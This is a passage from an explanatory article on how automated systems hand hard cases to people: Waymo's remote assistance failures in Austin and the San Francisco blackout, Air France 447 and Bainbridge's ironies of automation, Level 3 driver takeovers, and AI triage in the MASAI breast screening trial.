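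*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report of Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation, criticised this arrangement. It found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies that had workers overseas and a substantial share of workers without a US licence. The report also objected to communication delays. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to the Philippines. Other companies gave averages from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice.

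Network delay matters less than the report implies. An extra tenth of a second to reach Manila or Cebu would be critical for someone steering, but a worker who takes several seconds to study a scene and answer a question will hardly notice it. The wait for a free worker can be far longer. The objection about licences is stronger, because traffic rules differ between countries and passing a licence test is independent evidence that a person knows them. Even so, the wrong answer in Austin came from a worker in the United States, in Michigan.

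### What the companies would not disclose

Markey asked how often cars request help, per mile or per trip, and how often the worker's answer changes what the car does. All seven companies refused to say. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. May Mobility argued that companies count requests differently, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies.

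The companies have a case for the practice. A person can resolve in seconds an odd situation that might otherwise strand a passenger, and each answer can become training data so that the car doesn't need to ask next time. Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially. It also paid TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its practices matched an industry standard for remote assistance.

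Waymo also argues that the number of requests is little indication of how well its cars drive. That is largely right for crashes, because Waymo's crash record covers every driverless mile, including those on which a worker helped. The record already measures the car and the workers together, so a high rate of requests would not make it worse.

How often a fleet needs help matters because the crash record comes from a period when workers were nearly always available, so it can't show what would happen if they weren't. If workers fell behind, a fleet that needs an answer once every thousand miles would barely be affected, while one that needs an answer every five miles could come to a halt. City officials need to know this rate when they plan for an emergency.

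Markey also asked for details of any crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had had no such crashes or near misses. Five weeks after the incident in Austin, Waymo declined to answer, again citing confidentiality.

### The school bus in Austin

Waymo's cars already had a record of passing stopped school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to an August 2025 software release. A car would stop for a bus, then drive on because its software determined that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had corrected the software in all 3,067 affected cars by November 17.

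The incident on January 12, 2026 happened after that correction and unfolded differently. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has no divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

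An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo car's right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

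The software recognised a hard case, stopped and passed the question to a person, as designers of selective prediction hope it will. The car would have obeyed the law if it had then waited for the bus to leave. The error came from the fallback, the remote worker, and the car's ability to reject advice did not prevent it. The software could check that the road ahead was clear, but it relied on the worker to answer the question that determined whether driving on was legal.

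The NTSB has not explained why the worker answered "No", but a driver at the scene would have had several advantages. The driver would probably have seen the bus slow down and put out its arms, and could have checked the pavement for children. The worker saw the bus only after it had stopped, through the car's cameras and across several lanes. Flashing lights can also look dark at any one moment, especially in a still image or a poor video stream. A driver could have kept watching and corrected a first impression, whereas a Waymo worker typically answers within seconds and moves on to another request. Waymo measures its workers on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly.

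The wording of the prompt may have made things worse. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and the car went ahead if the answer to either was "No". Asking them separately would have shown which fact the worker got wrong. A safer design could also require a second worker to confirm a "No", because a wrong "No" may put a car among children crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" delays the passenger by a minute.

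However, drivers at the scene did not necessarily behave better. Six vehicles passed the bus, and people were driving five of them. Those drivers may have ignored the signals or not noticed them. Comparing the remote worker with an ideal driver therefore overstates how well people actually drove on East Oltorf Street that morning. But a company, unlike individual drivers, can correct a fault in its prompts or training for every car at once.

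As of September 2026, the NTSB still described its account as preliminary, and no final report appears to have followed. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the recorded school bus incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The public figures do not show how many of the violations followed a worker's wrong answer and how many the software made by itself.

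### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a worker to confirm before crossing. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections and added to the congestion.

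Waymo gave the state regulator data listing 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, a count that covers stops of two minutes or more, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, a city planning agency, therefore overstated the number of cars when it described the stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

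According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two cars themselves. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's representative told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

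City staff could not get through to Waymo either. At a hearing on March 2, 2026, the head of the city's emergency department said her staff had called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the streets. The blackout had therefore overloaded both the people who advise the cars and the people who answer the city's calls about them.

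At the hearing, Waymo accepted responsibility for the poor communication. Its managers said the cars had coped well at first, but that problems grew as the blackout continued into the evening. The utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic, and Waymo had not wanted to cancel trips with passengers on board. It suspended service that evening and resumed the next afternoon.

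Driving-safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The company's account supports his diagnosis, since most crossings succeeded and the cars that stalled were following their instructions. Suspending service earlier would have meant fewer cars on the streets when the backlog formed, but also more people looking for a ride while the city's trains were running a reduced service.

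### Why a surge overwhelms the workers

Waymo has not said how many requests its cars sent during the blackout, but a simple calculation shows how a backlog forms. Assume that 70 workers are on duty, that any of them can answer any request, and that each request takes 30 seconds of a worker's time. The first figure is Waymo's from two months after the blackout. The second assumption is generous, because workers hold certificates for different tasks. The 30 seconds is invented. Each worker then answers two requests a minute:

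**capacity = 70 × 2 = 140 requests per minute**

If requests arrive faster than that, the queue grows by the difference every minute until the rate falls or more workers log on. Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, or 400 miles a minute, so 140 requests a minute would be roughly one every three miles.

Suppose cars make an average of 112 requests a minute on an ordinary evening, which is 80% of capacity. If cars run into difficulties independently, the number of requests typically varies by about its square root, here about 11. Demand would then exceed 140 in fewer than one minute in a hundred, and any queue would clear almost at once. A manager looking at months of such evenings would reasonably conclude that 70 workers were enough.

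Now suppose the power fails in an area with 800 cars, and each car sends one extra request every ten minutes. That adds 80 requests a minute, for a total of 192, so the queue grows by 52 a minute. After ten minutes, about 520 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait nearly four minutes for an answer. (The real queue would grow a little more slowly, because a waiting car may not send a second request.) If all the cities share one queue, a car in Phoenix with an unrelated problem waits just as long. Keeping up would take 96 workers, so 26 more would have to be at their desks within minutes.

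The average conceals this danger because it comes from days when cars needed help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked lorry, and their requests were spread out over time. In a blackout, hundreds of cars ask for help at once for the same reason. This problem becomes harder to see as a fleet grows. Independent requests vary less relative to their average in a larger fleet, so a company can keep proportionally fewer spare workers and still answer promptly on normal days. But doubling the number of cars in the blackout area doubles the number of extra requests.

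Judging by the published figures, a shortage of workers seems to have been only part of the trouble in San Francisco. If all 7,000 crossings had produced a request, and these had been spread evenly between noon and 11 p.m., workers would have received about 11 a minute. Even the spare capacity in the example, 28 requests a minute, could have handled that alone. Either many requests came at once, or each took far longer than 30 seconds, or only a small part of the workforce could take them. At five minutes per request, for instance, 70 workers would clear only 14 a minute.

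Before Waymo gave its explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests were inadequate. He suggested that this could make such delays keep growing beyond what a lack of staff would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If a worker clears a car to go while the one in front is still waiting, the car can't move, and it may need to ask again once the road opens. Workers would have to release the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

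### Asking less often

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests. It now tells its cars when there is a regional power cut. Its product director told the hearing that at dark signals "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked during smaller outages.

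There is a good argument for this change, although it can look like a company responding to a safety failure by removing a safety check. The cars had crossed thousands of dark signals successfully, so a worker's confirmation probably added little in most cases. Chow's rule treats the penalty for asking as fixed, but here it rose with every car that joined the queue. A threshold that was sensible for one car at one broken light was therefore much too cautious for hundreds of cars in a blackout. The requests also shared a cause, so a single message about the power cut could replace thousands of separate answers.

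The drawback is that a car may now drive through an intersection where it should have asked for help. Waymo says police officers had to direct traffic at some intersections during the blackout, where cars should not have followed the four-way-stop rule. Its cars later proved unreliable at following officers' hand signals, which led to the November 2026 recall. Waymo instructs its cars to be more decisive during blackouts, when more officers are directing traffic. It has not published how often its cars mishandle dark signals with and without confirmation, so outsiders can't tell whether the change was worthwhile.

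Hiring more workers would help with unforeseen causes. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the hearing, urged Waymo to expand its staff and have a much larger workforce available in emergencies. He contrasted the hotline wait of more than 50 minutes with the legal limit of 30 seconds. Waymo said it had improved training for hotline staff and begun sorting problems by urgency, but it would not disclose its ratio of workers to cars or when its capacity would increase.

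Instructions written for a power cut don't help in other emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman calls for regulators to require proof that operators could handle an earthquake, which might cut the power, block streets and overload the phone network at the same time. A milder emergency came on November 18, 2026, when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars got stuck and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service in the city.

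A car that could get out of the way without waiting for a worker's answer would be less dangerous in all of these emergencies. Waymo designs its cars to pull over if they lose their connection, but in the blackout the connection seems to have held while the workers fell behind, and cars stayed where they were. Smith argues that the SAE standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop, and that a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over. If each request had a time limit, after which the car left the intersection and parked, a backlog of requests would be much less likely to block a street.

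## Autopilots and cars that hand control back to a person

A remote worker who advises robotaxis is waiting for questions, and the car can usually stand still until the worker answers. When the automation stops in an airliner or a partly automated car, the pilot or driver is already at the controls, which saves time. But that person may have had little to do for hours, and now has to steer while working out what has gone wrong.

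### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She argued that when designers consider people unreliable and automate as much as possible, they still leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Automation also takes away much of what people need to do those tasks well.

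Operators who have spent years watching a machine may perform like beginners when they have to take over, because skill fades without use. Researchers have measured this loss in doctors. In a plant, an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Takeovers also tend to come when something is already wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

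Operators also lose awareness of the situation. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over within seconds has no time for this and has to act on very little information.

Telling people to watch more closely doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so that the person takes over a process that is already out of control.

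In the invented example of the 1,000 cases, people got 20% of the hard cases wrong no matter how many easy ones the AI took. If Bainbridge is right, that error rate rises as the AI takes more cases. Better automation also makes handovers rarer, so people get even less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

The paper drew on existing studies of operators and attention and did not measure how often handovers cause accidents. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three fields three decades later and found that the ironies remained, although technology had become faster and more reliable. Its case studies can show that a problem persists but not how much harm it does.

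### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders from the seabed 23 months later. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight almost second by second.

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, at night and in slight turbulence. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at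 too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| First seconds | The co-pilot flying takes manual control and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and goes on for 54 seconds |
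| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The co-pilot who was flying kept pulling the nose up after the stall warning began, and neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. The captain did not identify the stall either.

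The autopilot's disconnection was an abstention on a hard case, although it followed fixed rules rather than a learned confidence score. Disconnecting was also sensible. The BEA warned that an autopilot acting on speeds that are wrong but agree with each other could move the control surfaces in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed. An evaluation of the autopilot alone would therefore record no error on this flight, and all the harm would fall under the fallback in the accounting identity.

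The case did not have to be hard for a person. The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds with no pilot input and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. The crew never applied Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust.

The way the handover happened made the pilots' task harder. It came without notice, and the iced probes that had stopped the autopilot also fed the pilots' displays, so the pilots lost reliable information at the same moment as the autopilot. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but did not display a message saying so. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The pilots had to work out the problem from its symptoms,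 without even a question like the one a Waymo car sends its remote worker.

The stall warning was misleading too. By design, it stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid. When the co-pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. By then it was probably too late to recover.

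BEA investigations do not assign blame. The report lists the pilots' inappropriate control inputs among the causes, along with their failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and their failure to recognise the stall. It also lists unclear displays and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. The report does not fault the autopilot for disconnecting, and it found that the engines and control surfaces responded correctly to the crew. Its list of causes does not include skills lost through automation. The co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at that altitude, so the accident supports Bainbridge's point about lack of practice better than the point about lost skill.

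The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of the same failure, unreliable airspeed, on Airbus A330s and A340s in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from some deliberate descents, the crews kept their altitude to within about 1,000 feet. But none of them appears to have applied the procedure either, and many crews who heard the stall warning thought it was false. The airlines' safety case relied on crews quickly diagnosing the failure and following the right checklist, but these crews got through by holding the aircraft roughly steady. The BEA included only cases with enough data to study, so an accident rate can't be calculated from these 13 recoveries and the one crash.

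### Takeover requests in Level 3 cars

Automated cars at Level 3 of the SAE scale hand over control in a similar way but are supposed to give notice. *Generative AI and Attentive User Interfaces* (2024) explains that the driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over if the system fails or the car is about to leave its operating domain. The car then issues a *takeover request*, using a light, a sound or a vibration. According to the paper, it is unclear how often cars make emergency requests.

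The time between the request and the point the system can't handle is the *time budget*. The European Union and many other countries approve such systems under UN Regulation 157, which gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car starts bringing itself to a stop. The car may begin stopping sooner after a severe failure.

On average, drivers need well under ten seconds to make their first move. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. The review cites a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, in which the average was 2.72 seconds and results ranged from 0.69 to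 19.79 seconds. A separate set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers averaged 1.14 seconds, perhaps because the drivers were expecting trouble.

These averages reveal little about the slowest drivers. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reused the meta-analysis data, notes that each figure is the mean for one experimental condition. Individual times are skewed, and some drivers take far longer than average. Traffic also affects takeover time. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

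A fast takeover can still be a bad one. In another experiment, drivers who had 5 seconds to take over acted after 2.10 seconds on average, while those who had 7 seconds acted after 2.89. The review found that people with less time tend to react sooner but overreact and drive worse. Air France 447 is an extreme example, because the co-pilot took control within seconds but the plane crashed.

Researchers therefore also measure how well people drive after taking over, using braking, sideways acceleration and how close they come to a collision. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that takeover safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. There is no agreed measure of takeover quality. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in use, and some of them conflict. For example, braking very hard may keep the car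 further from the obstacle ahead, which counts as a success on one measure, but it is also abrupt and uncomfortable.

Experimenters recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments commonly use 7 seconds, though some researchers found that drivers given that long were still poorly aware of their surroundings. Across the studies that Liang and colleagues compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to act, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds. By that standard, the regulation's 10 seconds is enough for an average driver but leaves a slow driver in heavy traffic little time to spare.

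Much longer warnings may not help, because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose setting the warning time for each takeover by predicting how long that particular driver will need and adding a margin. The car would then have to assess both the driver's readiness and the road, and an error about either could leave the driver too little time.

Much of this research uses driving simulators, where people know they are taking part in a study and can't be hurt. These experiments are good at showing that more time or lighter traffic changes behaviour, but less reliable for estimating how many owners would respond properly after months of uneventful trips.

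### Why Mercedes withdrew its system

Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in the United States in late 2023. According to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, it was the only system for personal cars there that let drivers take their eyes off the road. It worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles per hour. WardsAuto reported that Mercedes left it out of the 2026 S-Class, and EVMagz expected the electric EQS to lose it too. In November 2026, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* described both Mercedes and BMW as giving up Level 3 for now.

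The reported reasons for Mercedes's withdrawal of the system are mainly commercial and legal, so the withdrawal is not evidence that drivers were taking over badly. The company told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the system's value to customers and US regulation, which requires approval state by state. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers.

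The narrow operating domain made the system less useful, but it also made handovers easier. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 180 metres in 10 seconds. Mercedes is working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour, at which a car covers about 360 metres in the same time. The car would have to detect problems about twice as far ahead, or begin to slow down while it waited for the driver. Mercedes would also have to add backup steering, braking and power so that the car could keep control after a fault.

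For now, Mercedes is concentrating on Level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise all the time. From spring 2027, one of them will steer, change lanes and overtake on approved US highways at up to 85 miles per hour with the driver's hands off the wheel (DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*). It can go more than twice as fast as Drive Pilot partly because the driver is responsible for noticing trouble. Bainbridge thought people could not keep up this kind of monitoring for long. Level 2 drivers often have to step in without any request from the car, so they may get less warning than Level 3 drivers.

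### Making the handover safer

Aviation gives the best reason to think that automation can improve safety overall even when it hands emergencies back to people. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply since the 1960s, while airlines adopted more automation. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because total risk can fall if handovers are rare enough, even though pilots do worse on the few emergencies they receive. But engines, navigation, weather radar and training also improved over that period, so the trend alone can't show how much of the gain came from automation. It also can't show how many of the remaining accidents better handovers would prevent.

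Training is the most obvious remedy, but its content matters. Both co-pilots of Air France 447 had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the six months before the accident. The exercise did not reproduce the many messages they received over the Atlantic, and crews knew the scenario in advance. The BEA recommended practising stalls and manual flying at high altitude, and adding surprise to the exercises. Its reasoning is plausible, but it is based on one accident and several near misses, not on a trial comparing crews with and without the new training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

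Earlier warnings have better experimental support, because drivers in the takeover studies generally did better with more time, up to a point. Early warning helps most when the system can predict its limit, such as the end of a stretch of motorway where it is allowed to drive. It would not have helped much over the Atlantic, where the speed readings failed within seconds. The crew needed an explanation more than extra notice, and the BEA asked regulators to study a dedicated warning for that fault.

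An automatic stop removes the need for a quick human response. Bainbridge recommended it wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. For faults that develop within seconds, she called for a reliable automatic response, and said that if none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, the plant should not be built. An aircraft can't stop in the air, but it could hold its wings level and keep a safe pitch and thrust while the crew works out what is wrong. The BEA's simulation gives some reason to think doing so would have kept Air France 447 out of trouble for the first minute, although the investigators did not test such a mode.

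A Level 3 car can stop if its driver has fallen asleep, which is much better than continuing with nobody in control. In a 40-mile-per-hour traffic jam, the cars behind have time to react. At 81 miles per hour, a car that can't reach the shoulder and stops in its lane creates the same danger as a robotaxi stopped on a freeway. Measuring how often drivers ignore a request to take over, and what happens after the car stops, would require data from large numbers of Level 3 cars in ordinary use. That data will be harder to collect now that Mercedes and BMW have stepped back from Level 3.

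## Breast screening that sends low-risk images to fewer readers

In the best-tested arrangement for breast cancer screening, the AI scores each mammogram (a breast X-ray) for the risk of cancer, and the score determines whether one radiologist or two will read it. The AI does not decide any case by itself. Unlike a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected, the radiologists have more than a few seconds to decide, and they stay in practice because they read images every week.

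A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women found that sending low-risk images to fewer readers cut radiologists' reading by 44% without an unacceptable rise in missed cancers. Other researchers have proposed letting software clear the easiest images without a human reader. That would save far more work, but the evidence for it is weaker.

### Double reading and interval cancers

Screening programmes invite women who mostly have no symptoms, so very few of the images show cancer. In Norway in 2024, screening found cancer in 0.63% of the women who attended (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). Two radiologists read every mammogram there, as in most organised European programmes. If either finds a mammogram suspicious, radiologists usually discuss it at a consensus meeting, also called arbitration, to decide whether to recall the woman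 for further tests.

Double reading takes many extra readings for each additional cancer it finds. A meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* found that it detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of radiologists to do this work.

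Screening in Germany detected only about 70% of breast cancers even though two readers checked each mammogram, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. When researchers looked back at the earlier mammograms, 20–30% of interval cancers had already shown highly suspicious signs. The interval cancer rate is therefore a good test of any change to screening, but it takes two years to measure.

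### How the trial divided the images

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to a procedure in which fewer readers examined low-risk images.

1. A program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would receive each score.
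2. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those scoring 10 go to two, and the second can see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images unaided. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then switches on marks that highlight suspicious spots.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her or refers her to a consensus meeting. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the instruction is to recall her unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.

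The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. In their safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues showed that the score separated the examinations sharply.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
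|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

More than half of all the cancers found were in the riskiest 1% of examinations. But the table counts only cancers found at screening, and the score is much worse at picking out those that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison, found that the version of Transpara used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers but only 45.0% of interval cancers. With a newer version, the first figure rose to 93.5% and the second was almost unchanged at 44.5%. The newer version is therefore better at flagging cancers that radiologists already find, but it still doesn't give a score of 10 to more than half of the interval cancers, which are the hard cases.

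### What the trial found

The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
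|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of cancer-free women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The trial tested *non-inferiority*, meaning the researchers aimed to rule out an unacceptable loss rather than prove a gain. They decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers with AI-supported reading, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.20, the procedure passed narrowly. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that interval cancers fell. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening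 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) described the result as a 12% reduction in cancer diagnoses, which is the best single estimate but could easily be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically stronger, but its value to patients is harder to judge. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably have been found later, at the next screening or after it, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should show whether women in the AI group have fewer advanced cancers.

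The results come from experienced radiologists at a single reading centre, using one make of mammography machine and one AI system. A non-randomised comparison from routine screening in Denmark offers some support. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the number of readings fell by 33.5% with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

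### Triage or marks

MASAI changed several things at once. The AI's score determined how many radiologists read an image (the triage). It also gave them a guide to how suspicious to be, and the AI's marks on the image showed them where to look. Because the trial had only two groups, it can't separate these effects.

Triage alone is unlikely to have caused the rise in detection. Removing an image's second reader doesn't help anyone find a cancer in it, and the earlier meta-analysis suggests that a few more cancers would be missed. The scores and marks probably more than made up for those misses. If so, a clinic that adopts the triage without showing readers the scores and marks can't expect the Swedish results, and might see a small fall in detection instead.

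*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of different designs, found a similar pattern. Triage left detection almost unchanged, with a ratio of 1.02. Showing marks during a single reading gave a ratio of 1.31, but this estimate comes from two American studies and has a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.91. The triage ratio is also of limited value, because the researchers had set their thresholds to preserve the programmes' existing sensitivity. A trial with four groups (triage only, marks only, both and neither) would compare the two uses directly.

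Whichever part of the system produced the results, this division of labour avoids the main danger of leaving hard cases to people, which is that they become a weaker fallback than before or receive cases late or without explanation. Two radiologists still read the images most likely to show cancer, and they now also have a warning and a set of marks to help them.

A person also still reads every image, so the AI's coverage, the share of cases it handles by itself, is zero. A radiologist can still find a cancer that the AI scored low, and radiologists found 36 cancers among the images scoring 1 to 9. They also overruled high scores, recalling only 38.9% of the women the AI placed in the riskiest 1%. This protection could weaken over time. Lång and colleagues warn that good results may lead radiologists to rely too much on the AI. A single reader who has seen thousands of low scores confirmed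 may start to only glance at such images.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with risk scores of 1 to 7. If nobody had read those examinations, the total number of readings would have fallen by about 80% instead of 44%, but about 2.5% of the cancers found at screening would have been missed.

Letting software clear images in this way is called *rule-out*. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated rule-out on 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. The software, Mirai, predicts a woman's risk of cancer over the next year. Radiologists had recalled 716 of the women with cancer and missed the other 148.

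| | Rule out scores up to 0.05 | Rule out scores up to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that nobody reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| False alarms avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed in the remaining images | 129 | 66 |

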